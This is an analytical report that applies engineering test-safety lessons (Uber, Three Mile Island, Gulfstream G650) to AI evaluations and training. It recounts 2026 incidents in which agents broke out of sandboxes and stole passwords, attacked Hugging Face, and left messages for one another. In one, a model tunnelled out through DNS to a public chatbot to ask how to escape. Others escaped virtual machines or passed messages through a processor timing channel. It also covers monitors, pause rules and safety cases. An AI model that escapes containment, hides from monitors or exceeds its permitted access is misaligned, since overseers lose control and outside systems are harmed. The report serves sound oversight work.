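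Experience encourages the habit. The operator had driven the test route 73 times in self-driving mode. If the system made a dangerous mistake on, hypothetically, one trip in 1,000, the chance of driving 73 trips without seeing one would be 0.999^73, or 93 per cent. Nearly every operator would therefore learn that watching the road makes no difference.

The same effect cancels some of the benefit of improving the system. Suppose engineers reduce dangerous mistakes from one trip in 100 to one in 1,000, but the operators become less attentive as a result and miss one mistake in three instead of one in 20. Accidents then fall by only about a third, from 5 to about 3.3 per 10,000 trips, although dangerous mistakes fell by 90%.

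The one-in-ten failure rate used earlier for operators applies to people responding to an alarm. The operator in Tempe got no useful alarm and had to notice the danger herself, at a moment she couldn't predict, on a route Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on that trip. One operator on one night isn't enough to establish a general error rate, but planners who rely on someone to watch without an alarm should assume a failure rate much higher than one in ten.

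### What makes a watcher more reliable

An automatic alert helps most, because the supervisor can respond to a signal instead of having to spot the problem unaided. The alert has to come early enough for the supervisor to act. In Volvo's simulations, its collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, compared with 0.2 seconds for Uber's alert.

A second person helps if the two are likely to notice different things. If each independently looks away a third of the time, both are looking away only a ninth of the time. But two colleagues can distract each other, or each can assume that the other is watching. Uber later dealt with this by giving the two people separate jobs, so that the person in the driving seat only watched the road and took over when necessary.

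An active task keeps people alert only if it directs their attention to the hazard. Uber's tablet gave the operator something to do, but it drew her eyes from the road. The worker who measures the level in a petrol tank by hand every few minutes has a better task, because doing it means finding out how full the tank is. Someone supervising an AI evaluation could make an hourly list of the computers the agents had contacted, which would be more useful than watching text scroll on a screen.

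Shorter shifts are a sensible precaution because attention tends to fade during a long watch, but the Uber case provides little evidence for them. The operator's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 15 minutes after she entered public roads, so a shift short enough to prevent it would have been impractical. Investigators also ruled out fatigue as a factor.

Managers can also test the watchers, as Lochbaum proposed for the checkers at Millstone. In an AI company, they could slip a fake record of an agent escaping into the material reviewers read. If a reviewer catches all of 30 planted cases, the managers can be about 95 per cent confident that the reviewer misses no more than one in ten. Planted cases also let reviewers see a failure more often than once a year.

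### Who could stop a run at OpenAI

Before July 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI could investigate an alert and advise whether to stop an evaluation, as they did on 27 June. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" over pausing a run, isolating systems, informing affected outsiders and approving a restart. That wording suggests these rights were unclear during the incident.

The company also found that the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security specialist who sees an agent scanning a network may regard it as an intruder to shut out, while a researcher who studies model behaviour may worry more that agents are cooperating. OpenAI wants its new procedure to specify which teams must take part in the response.

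| OpenAI's rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitors that read models' reasoning notify security and research staff, with a goal of 30 minutes | Introduced |
| The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment | Introduced |
| If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity | Introduced |
| Software ends the evaluation if nobody answers the page | In development |
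| A tool halts evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type | In development |
| A list states which behaviour requires escalation, and what response each level of severity calls for | In development |

The 30-minute pause is the most important change because staff would now need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June the staff on call needed a reason to stop it. They had already established that the scanning was real, so on a plain reading the new rule would have required them to pause. The rule would be weaker if staff could also call an alert false when the activity was real but seemed harmless. OpenAI could prevent this by defining a false alert as one where the reported event did not happen.

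On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, and agents began reading stored passwords and keys at 14:43. Under the pause rule, if notification had taken the full 30 minutes and staff had then used the full 30 minutes to investigate, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the theft. However, that alert came from a security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, so the rule would need to cover both.

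An hour may still be too long. On 11 July, agents extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 and posted live passwords from it to their message board within 26 minutes. For the most severe alerts, it would be safer if software paused the run immediately and staff decided whether to resume it.

False alarms would interrupt research, but their effect on staff is a bigger worry. Suppose a company carries out 10,000 runs a day, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor catches that run but also flags one in 1,000 of the safe ones. Staff would then receive about ten false alerts for every real one. If each pause lasted half an hour, the false alerts would take up about five hours of running time a day, which is little when spread over 10,000 runs. But people who have cleared ten false alerts in a row may clear the eleventh without looking, for the same reason that the Uber operator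 stopped watching the road. Reducing false alerts is therefore part of making the pause rule work.

Ending a run automatically when nobody answers is a sound plan because it prevents a sleeping or overloaded employee from leaving a dangerous evaluation running. It doesn't help when someone answers and makes the wrong decision, so each run also needs one named person who decides. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity together, but when three teams share a duty, each may wait for the others. The research team may also want the results. A nuclear plant would give the decision to the person responsible for the plant. The closest equivalent at an AI company is someone responsible for the computers and networks that the agents could reach.

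### Outside supervisors inside the company

Some of these weaknesses would remain even with a named person in charge, because that person works for a company that wants the evaluation finished. Outside evaluators could instead work inside the company, with access to its monitoring and perhaps the power to stop a run.

The main advantage of outsiders is that they have less to gain from finishing on time. They may also question what insiders now consider normal, as the controller did when he realised that a flight with an ordinary flight plan was a test flight. The review by METR and Redwood Research shows that outsiders can understand a company's records within days and disagree with its conclusions, but it came after the attack. If outsiders had been there in early July, they might have read the message board before the evaluations resumed, and they could now give a second account of who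 approved the restart.

OpenAI already has two bodies that oversee its safety work. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of the company's own safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides what the company calls independent oversight. These bodies can set policy and review an incident, but they can't replace someone on duty when an agent escapes at night.

There are several arguments against embedding outsiders. Few people have the skills, and many of them work for the companies they would supervise, or hope to. Outsiders may hesitate to object if the company pays them or controls their access. They would also see unreleased models and security weaknesses, so each one would add a way for secrets to leak. They would be as prone to complacency as anyone else, since most of what they watched would be uneventful.

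Outsiders could also weaken existing supervision, because employees may relax if they believe somebody else is checking. The XL Airways flight carried an official from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, whose duties included issuing the aircraft's new airworthiness certificate. The official was on board to travel to Frankfurt and had no part in supervising the checks. An outside evaluator who works on site but has no defined role would give no more protection than that official did.

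A review before the test is a cheaper alternative. After the Uber crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test. A group of experts would judge each application, which would have to include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. The experts might well have objected when Uber removed the second operator, if Uber had been required to report the change. But experts who approve a plan in advance cannot respond when the test departs from it. An application for the XL Airways flight would have shown the check at a safe height, but the captain could still have started it at 4,000 feet.

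Embedded evaluators are therefore most useful during the run, and it would be reasonable to let an outside evaluator pause a run for up to a day. To resume sooner, a named executive would have to give written reasons, which the evaluator could send to the board or a regulator. If evaluators could only advise, managers in a hurry could ignore them. Giving them full control would blur responsibility, because the company must answer for its own systems. If an evaluator pauses a run by mistake, the company loses at most a day of testing.

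## Running the test, stopping it and restarting

Someone who can stop a test still has to decide when to do so, often while tired and hoping for a result. Planners can make much of that decision in advance. They divide the run into steps of increasing difficulty and predict the result of each. They put hold points between the steps, where the run pauses until a named person has checked the conditions and agreed to continue. They also write abort criteria, which are conditions that end the run as soon as they occur.

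### How large a step to take

The right size for a step depends on how much margin is left and how fast the test is using it up. Suppose engineers load a new bridge with weights and measure how far it sags. The remaining margin *m* is the extra sag the bridge can take before damage, and each tonne so far has added a sag of *k*. To stay safe even if the next tonnes have twice the effect of the last ones, they must keep the next load *h* within

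*h* ≤ *m* / (2*k*)

With 40 millimetres of margin and 2 millimetres of sag per tonne, they can add at most 10 tonnes. If the bridge sags by the expected 20 millimetres, half the margin remains, so the next step can be at most 5 tonnes. The steps therefore shrink as the test approaches the limit.

Suppose the 10 tonnes produce a sag of 30 millimetres. The engineers should stop, even if the step ended safely and the formula would still allow another 1.7 tonnes. They may have used the same calculation that predicted the wrong sag to estimate where damage begins, so they no longer know how much margin they have.

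Small steps give less warning when a system changes abruptly. A wing loses lift suddenly when it stalls, and an agent that finds a password can reach new computers within seconds. Planners testing such systems have to rely more on containment and on signs that come before the change.

An abort criterion should be measurable and leave people time to act, like an alarm on a petrol tank that sounds before the tank overflows. The test also needs a safe way to stop. At Chernobyl, the emergency shutdown probably made the power surge worse.

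No list of criteria covers everything, so the plan also needs a general rule. If the crew can't reach the conditions for the next step, they end the run and send any new plan back for approval. Under this rule, the Chernobyl crew would have ended the test when the power settled at 200 megawatts instead of 700.

### A sample plan for a physical test

The petrol tank described earlier needs a first fill with water to check that it holds and that its gauge, alarm and trip work. The crew pump at 600 cubic metres an hour, so the level should rise by 1.2 metres an hour. They slow to 120 cubic metres an hour near the top. The tolerances below are illustrative, and a real site would take them from its own design.

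| Hold point | What the test director checks before going on | Stop during the next stage if |
|---|---|---|
| Empty tank | The inlet valve closes by hand, and the water has somewhere to drain | The gauge differs by more than 0.1 metres from the level calculated from the flow |
| 5 metres | There are no leaks, and the ground has sunk no more than predicted | The gauge is wrong, or one side of the tank sinks faster than the other |
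| 15 metres | The same | The same |
| 19.6 metres | The flow is down to the lower rate, and a worker is measuring the level by hand | The alarm has not sounded at 19.75 metres |
| 19.8 metres | The alarm sounded within 0.02 metres of its setting | The trip has not closed the valve at 19.95 metres |

Comparing the gauge with the flow would reveal a stuck gauge, like the one at Buncefield, in about five minutes. Slowing the flow gives the crew more time at the most dangerous stage. If the trip fails, the water takes 20 minutes to rise from the trip's setting to the rim, compared with two minutes at the pipeline's full rate. A crew that waits until the water reaches 19.95 metres still has over 12 minutes to close the valve by hand.

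### A sample plan for an AI evaluation

A hacking evaluation becomes more difficult with more agents and longer runs, as well as with harder tasks. This plan increases the exposure tenfold at the later stages.

| Stage | Exposure | Go on if |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | No agents | The boundary check passes, a planted escape raises an alert, and the stop command works |
| 1 | 10 agents for 1 hour, with classifiers blocking and tasks that people have solved | Staff have read all ten records and can explain every unusual action |
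| 2 | The same agents and tasks, with classifiers only recording | The score rose by about as much as predicted |
| 3 | 50 agents for 2 hours, with harder tasks | Staff have explained every attempt to reach a blocked address |
| 4 | 250 agents for 4 hours | The run ends here, and more exposure needs a new approval |

Any of the following would stop all the agents, since the others may share the same opportunity:

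- Data reaches an address outside the approved list, even if no useful reply comes back.
- One agent reads something that another has written.
- An agent obtains a password or permission that the testers did not give it.
- The monitor or the logs stop working.
- The agents solve more tasks than the highest prediction. The sandbox was approved for a weaker model, and it may not hold this one.

A stage without escapes is only limited evidence that the next, larger stage will be safe. As with the 100 clean runs in the earlier example, *n* agent-hours without an escape are still consistent with a true rate as high as about 3/*n* per agent-hour. At that rate, the next stage, which has ten times as many agent-hours, would produce about 30 escapes. A stage with only twice as many would produce about six.

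Counting escape attempts helps because they are more common than escapes. Suppose agents make 50 attempts for every escape. After 100 agent-hours without an attempt, the rate of attempts could be as high as 0.03 an hour, which means 0.0006 escapes an hour. The next 1,000 agent-hours would then produce at most 0.6 escapes on average. This assumes that agents act independently and that the monitor recognises attempts.

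### The rolls before the Gulfstream G650 crash

Gulfstream, an American aircraft maker, had two warnings before it lost a G650 business jet in April 2011. Its crews were testing takeoffs in which one engine fails at the worst moment. A pilot's account, *Gulfstream G650 Accident Report* (2012), calls these tests one of the most hazardous parts of the programme, because crews fly the aircraft to its limits and repeat the test at different weights and balances.

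On 2 April, the right wing stalled during one of these takeoffs at Roswell, New Mexico. AIN (2012) reports that the aircraft rolled to the right, its wingtip touched the runway, and it hit a concrete structure and a weather station before catching fire. All four people on board, two pilots and two flight test engineers, died.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Close to the ground, changes in airflow give a wing more lift at a given angle but make it stall at a smaller one. According to the NTSB, Gulfstream had allowed for this effect but overestimated the angle at which the G650 would stall near the runway.

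Gulfstream's crews were also aiming for a takeoff safety speed that was too low. This is the speed at which an aircraft can climb away safely on one engine. Lift grows with the square of speed, so to fly 5 per cent slower, the pilot has to raise the nose to an angle that would give about 11 per cent more lift at the original speed (1/0.95² ≈ 1.11). Raising the nose brings the wing closer to a stall, and the crews' margin before a stall was already smaller than they thought.

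The stall warning, which shakes the pilot's control column, was based on the same estimate. AOPA's *NTSB faults Gulfstream for G650 test crash* notes that neither the shaker nor the audible warnings came on before the stall. The lack of warnings could not have shown the crew that the estimate was right, because the stall warning depended on it.

On two flights before the April 2011 crash of a Gulfstream G650, the aircraft had rolled without a command from the pilots. The NTSB found that these rolls indicated an overestimated stall angle and that Gulfstream did not investigate them adequately, as quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Gulfstream G650 N652GD, Saturday 2 April 2011*. The NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight, Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation GVI (G650)* (2012) treats the maximum lift near the ground as a central safety issue.

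The speeds were the second result that didn't match the predictions. AVweb's *NTSB* reports that when crews missed the target speed, they made increasingly aggressive attempts to reach it. A hold point after each flight would have required someone to explain why an experienced crew kept missing a speed that was achievable according to the calculations. The most likely explanation was that the calculations were wrong.

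The NTSB lists Gulfstream's aggressive test schedule, poorly defined roles and hazards that the company had not fully identified as contributing factors in the crash. It does not claim that haste alone caused it, and a team with more time could also have misread the rolls. But a tight schedule makes a team more reluctant to pause, and the two rolls had done no harm that would justify a delay. Written criteria help because the team agrees to pause before anyone knows how long the delay will be. The rule "Any roll the pilot did not command stops the series until engineers explain it" would have been enough to pause the tests.

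### Putting the protections back

At the end of a run, staff have to undo every bypass and confirm that each protection works. A forgotten bypass stays dangerous long after the test ends. The best-known example is from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted on 28 March 1979.

The Three Mile Island accident began when the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but two valves between them and the steam generators were shut when they should have been open. Atomic Insights' *Sabotage may have started Three Mile Island accident* explains that the operators saw the emergency pumps running and assumed that water was flowing. After eight minutes, one of them noticed that the valves were shut and opened them.

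The usual explanation, which nobody has proved, is that staff closed the valves two days earlier to test the emergency pumps and never reopened them. They may instead have reopened the valves as the procedure required, and someone may then have closed them again by mistake. Atomic Insights suggests sabotage, mainly because the coincidence is improbable, but that is weak evidence when forgetting is such an ordinary mistake. The eight minutes probably did not decide the outcome, because a stuck relief valve was letting water escape from the reactor and the operators cut back its emergency cooling.

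The working habits at the plant are better documented. The presidential inquiry, known as the Kemeny Commission, described them in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. Staff hung tags on the control panel to mark equipment that was out of service, and operators testified that one tag covered the indicator light of one of the two valves. A shift supervisor said that at least 52 alarms were always lit. The commission found that nobody systematically checked the state of the plant or the position of its valves when shifts changed. If the valves had been shut since the test, several crews took over the reactor without finding out.

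A second person should therefore check each restored protection in person. If the technician forgets a step one time in 100 and the checker misses the omission one time in ten, the protection stays off once in 1,000 tests. If the checker only reads the technician's completed form instead of going to the valve, the figure stays close to one in 100.

It is better still to check that the system is doing its job. A flow reading would have shown whether water was reaching the steam generators, which running pumps did not show. The plant should also repeat the check at every shift change, because a valve can move after the second person has left.

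After an AI evaluation, staff need to turn the classifiers back on, cancel the passwords they issued, close any temporary connections and lock away the version of the model with weakened refusals. A second person can then send a dangerous request to confirm that the classifier blocks it, and check that the old passwords fail by trying them. Deleting whatever the agents have stored is just as important. In July, agents at OpenAI used material left over from an earlier attack to regain control of a server.

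### How AISI resumed its evaluations

After an incident, staff have to restore the protections and show that the plan was sound enough to use again. AISI had to make this judgement after its agents acted against real people and organisations in July. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI says the evaluation team began reviewing the activity within minutes and then stopped all related evaluations.

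The institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it has made all three:

| Change | The weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Tighter controls on internet access | Agents had used open access, meant to imitate an attacker's tools, against real systems |
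| Monitoring of evaluations in real time | Staff could otherwise learn of an action only after it had happened |
| New thinking about the design of evaluations and their environments | Errors in the instructions had led some agents to think the task was impossible within its limits |

Several AISI teams did the work with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They also changed how the institute decides about risk during an evaluation. That change matters because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, and better monitoring alone would not have corrected that judgement.

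AISI calls this a first phase and says it can resume most of its evaluation activity, so some work was still on hold in October. By mid-October the institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a minister quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not say which kinds of tests these were.

On 23 October, three weeks after it announced the restart, AISI published its study of why the model had behaved as it did. That order is defensible if the new controls would hold whatever the cause of the behaviour. It would be harder to defend if AISI were relying on better instructions to keep agents within their limits, because it would first need to know how much the instructions had affected the model's behaviour.

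### An agent that asked a chatbot for help

OpenAI restarted in stages after the attack on Hugging Face. It first paused research use of its most capable models wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way of running code. OpenAI says it assessed each type of work individually; some resumed and some needed further changes. In August it also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Smaller runs restarted first, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the largest run stayed on hold until the smaller ones had produced more evidence.

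On 20 September an agent got out of one of the rebuilt sandboxes. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes the events using OpenAI's incident report. The agent's task in training was to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its search tool returned unrelated material, it tried the large search engines directly, but the sandbox blocked them.

The model then looked for other services it could reach and found the resolver, part of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. A resolver that doesn't know a name passes the query on to other computers, so the query can carry a message out. The model used this route to reach a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France and got the right answer after two failed attempts.

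The model sent 18 more questions. Fourteen passed on clues from the task. In the other four, it asked for ways to run web searches, open sites or leave the sandbox by a different route. Most of the replies were no use, and the model told its user that it couldn't identify the author. From this account, the incident doesn't appear to have harmed anyone outside, unlike the July attack. It was serious because the model asked those four questions, and because a sandbox that OpenAI believed to be closed had leaked so easily.

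The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The software should have stopped the run automatically, but failed to. According to OpenAI, this failure led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

This is a new kind of failure among these incidents. In June, staff saw a real alert and judged it harmless. In September, the detection worked, but staff seem to have hesitated because of the automatic stop, which was meant to prevent hesitation. A responder who sees a run continue may reasonably assume that the software has detected nothing that requires stopping it. Under the 30-minute pause rule described earlier, staff would have stopped the run two hours sooner, although it is unclear whether the rule was already in force. Evaluators should test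 an automatic stop before each large run, as engineers test a trip, and responders need a standing instruction to stop the run themselves if it is still going.

For the run, OpenAI had written a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. According to its summary, the case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second held for this agent but not for others, since a search of the logs found requests that the monitor had rated too low. When a request reached the internet but returned nothing useful, the monitor sometimes classified it as not having reached the internet.

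A separate detector watched for unusual DNS traffic, but its settings excluded the environment where the agent was working. In chemical-plant terms, the detector was bypassed. Anyone who compared a list of the protections that were off with the safety case would have seen the gap.

### The pause and the terms of the restart

OpenAI paused all use of its most capable models with tools, including training and evaluation. It also abandoned training the model that had escaped. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) lists the repairs, which include blocking the route in two independent ways and restricting DNS queries to approved names and types. Zinner points out that the training process had already penalised the escape correctly. A penalty reduces how often a model repeats an act, but it comes after the act, so it can't contain the model.

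Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The main condition is that its most advanced models now train without live internet access. They practise on what the company calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages that they can search and browse. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI hasn't described those safeguards. An undefined condition is a poor hold point, because managers can declare it met whenever they want the access back.

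The isolation is also incomplete, because OpenAI kept some connections for measurement, logging and logins. Before the restart, it had its strongest models try to break out of copies of the system. They found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents escaped from their virtual machines, and others passed messages between isolated machines by changing how quickly a processor could load data.

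The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is narrower than claiming that no route remains, because it allows for difficult routes and for easy ones that a monitor would detect. In September the monitor did detect a problem, but the run continued for hours. The claim therefore also depends on the improvements the company says it made to its shutdown systems before resuming.

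Finding many flaws is good evidence of a serious search, but it also suggests that others remain. Testers can estimate how many by using two teams. If the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list. If its 15 flaws are also half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 are left.

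The estimate is too low if both teams tend to look in the same places. This is likely when both consist of copies of one AI model, so at least one team should use people or another developer's model. A search by today's strongest model is also weak evidence of what its successor could find. OpenAI acknowledges that more powerful models may discover unknown weaknesses (TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*), and it now repeats these tests continuously.

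A second team, METR and Redwood Research, said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs, and that by 22 October training had been running for three weeks.

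### Who should decide on a restart

OpenAI makes these decisions itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. It says that the advisory group "may" review such decisions. These rules cover moves to a new stage, so they might not cover a restart within the research stage, like those of July and October.

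Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, sees nothing wrong with leaving the choice to developers. In an interview that Zinner discusses, he compared containment failures to other engineering problems, in which a company finds the cause, fixes it and improves its process. He also thinks AI developers should spend far more on checking their work, and he welcomes outside auditors.

His view has some merit, because the developer knows its systems best and can act within hours. In September, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models and gave up a training run, apparently without any regulator forcing it to. The July restart also followed competent repairs, but the people in charge did not yet understand why agents had been attacking the server. A company that loses money every day it waits is badly placed to judge whether the cause it has found is the only one.

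A regulator can settle the matter. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC kept the undamaged reactor next door shut until 1985. No body has that power over AI training in Britain or the United States. AISI has the expertise, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. It also sees new models only under voluntary agreements, so it can hardly forbid a company to train one. AISI also approved its own restart, so the same objection applies to it on a smaller scale.

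The main drawback of outside approval is delay, as the six years at Three Mile Island show. Even a few months' delay could outlast an AI model's useful life, and managers who expect a delay may hesitate to report an incident or stop a run. Whether a restart needs outside approval should therefore depend on how far the failure went.

If a run meets an abort criterion but nothing leaves the test area, the person responsible for the computers and networks can approve the restart, but the head of the project should not. If an agent crosses the boundary, as in September, an outside evaluator should first repeat the escape against the repaired system and watch the automatic stop work. That might take days, and OpenAI's pause was long enough for it. If outsiders suffer harm, the board should decide after reading the evaluator's report, and the company should publish its reasons before restarting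 the run.

OpenAI has moved part of the way towards this. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be required before anyone continues a large reinforcement learning run. It regards full safety cases as a goal it is still working towards. For a restart, such a document should state the cause of the incident, the evidence for that cause, and what result would stop the run again. On 7 July, OpenAI's staff could have described their repairs to the server in detail, but they could not have stated the cause.

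## Judging AI test practice by engineering standards

A regulator, customer or board member judging a developer's tests can start with the engineering rules described so far. Since October 2026, official American guidance has also covered accidents in AI training and testing, and developers have published more about their own rules.

### Ten voluntary practices

Three US agencies wrote the guidance: NIST, which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which works on protecting the country's networks and infrastructure. They published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) on 16 October. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI), but they are mainly addressing organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. With details from a lawyers' summary in the National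 Law Review, the practices are:

1. Build technical controls. Give agents only the access their task needs, use each machine for a single run where possible, and expect agents to find the flaws.
2. Prepare the organisation. Agree on severity scores, hold drills, work with outside auditors and assess the risk before a run. Start only when the leadership is satisfied.
3. Monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. Plant traps, called canaries, that reveal an escaped agent.
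4. Protect the monitors. Keep agents away from the logs, try to defeat the monitors in tests, and assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on them.
5. Keep the evidence, including the model itself and the actions that controls rejected. Have people verify the key facts.
6. Shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, cancel any passwords they obtained and rebuild compromised machines.
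7. Before restarting, test the monitors and the shutdown, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Record the decision and the remaining risk.
8. Tell everyone whose systems an agent entered, including those it only passed through.
9. Meet any legal duty to report to the government, then share other details of incidents and near misses voluntarily.
10. Share information with the public when and where the rules require it.

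The replay in the seventh practice would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A replay on 7 July would probably have shown that OpenAI's rebuilt server blocked the old routes. But agents found new ones within a day. The agencies' advice to also check whether similar agents took part in an incident would have been more useful, because it would have led staff to the message board.

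The second practice is weaker than the nuclear rule it resembles, for two reasons. The company's leadership decides whether the risk is acceptable, although it may also want the results, and one assessment can cover several runs. Sharing an assessment saves work when the runs are identical, but a company could also apply an existing assessment to a new model.

### What counts as an incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the limits of the task or keep people in control. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

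A control incident does not require harm to anyone outside the company. The agent that used DNS to reach a chatbot on 20 September therefore caused one, as did the agents that took over OpenAI's package server in June. An open connection that an engineer finds before any agent has used it is a near miss.

The notes that agents left for each other in May are harder to classify, because the answer depends largely on how "significant" is interpreted. The agencies have left defining a common severity scale for later, so each developer still decides what is serious enough to count.

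The term "uninstructed" also excludes some accidents. If an outsider hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed. Anyone who asks a developer about its control incidents should therefore ask about these cases separately.

### The case for letting a run go ahead

The guidance calls for a risk assessment. OpenAI wants a safety case, which is more demanding and is the kind of written argument it prepared for the September run. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety-critical industries were the first to use such arguments, to show that a system was acceptably safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to the development of AI models as well as their release.

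The argument breaks a general claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a hacking evaluation, the general claim might be that the run will not harm outsiders, which could rest on three smaller claims: agents can't leave the sandbox, a monitor will detect any that do, and staff or software will then stop them in time. The evidence might be a check of the sandbox's boundary, a staged escape to test the monitor, and a timed test of the shutdown.

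A reader can test the argument by supposing that each claim is false in turn. If the chance of an escape is one in ten, and the monitor and the shutdown each fail one time in ten, the chance of an escape that nobody stops in time is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 1.9 per cent. Ignoring the chance that the shutdown fails gives 1 per cent, little more than half that figure. The two assumptions in OpenAI's summary of its September safety case concerned isolation and detection. Neither covered the response to an alert, which is what failed.

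In its September post, OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its guidelines are still specific enough to check. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI tells developers to store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Developers should also attack the sandbox with versions of the model taken from the training run, and test every service the model could access, including any stored copy of the internet.

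According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would read the safety case before approving a run, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Each could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a personal reason to find its faults, but it could also give them a reason to play down an incident.

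The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation. A company could therefore follow the guidelines closely and still run an evaluation like the one in July without a safety case.

### OpenAI's layers and its 35-second stop

On 18 November OpenAI described its four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. The balance between them changes as a model moves from research to use by employees and then to the public. In research, the company relies heavily on containment. Once employees can connect the model to the internet, internal messages and company code, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring.

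OpenAI has also built a central stop, called the Control Room, that stops all output from a research model within 35 seconds of a command. It works from the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each project having its own shutdown (OpenAI). This corrects a serious weakness, because the automatic stop failed in September. But the 35 seconds begin when someone gives the command. In September, the monitor took up to 15 minutes to raise an alert, and people took about two and a half hours to act on it.

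Automation could remove most of that delay. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that work now stops automatically if the monitor detects a model reaching the internet. With September's alert time, an automatic stop would have ended the run in about 16 minutes. The stop halts the model but may not end programs that agents have left running on other machines, a limit that an outsider should ask about.

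### Anthropic's and Google's equivalents

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case in form. It makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists the argument's limitations. But it assesses the danger from a group of models, so readers can't use it to decide whether a particular test should have gone ahead.

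Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers worked only from the report, so they could find gaps in its reasoning but couldn't check whether the sandboxes work as described.

Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing is useful for a different reason, because a company risks legal action if it misleads investors there. In the filing, Anthropic admits that monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The filing also states that the sessions in which Claude models entered outside systems involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An alert within 30 minutes, followed by an immediate stop, would have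 cut even the shortest session by 95 per cent.

Google's nearest equivalent is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version provides for safety case reviews before releasing models that reach certain danger thresholds, and before some large internal deployments. Google's model carried out its break-ins during a contractor's tests, which fall into neither category.

### The rules, the guidance and the evidence

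The table compares engineering rules from the earlier sections with the guidance and what the companies have published. The last column matters most to people without access to the companies' facilities.

| Engineering rule | Official US guidance | What developers say they do | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
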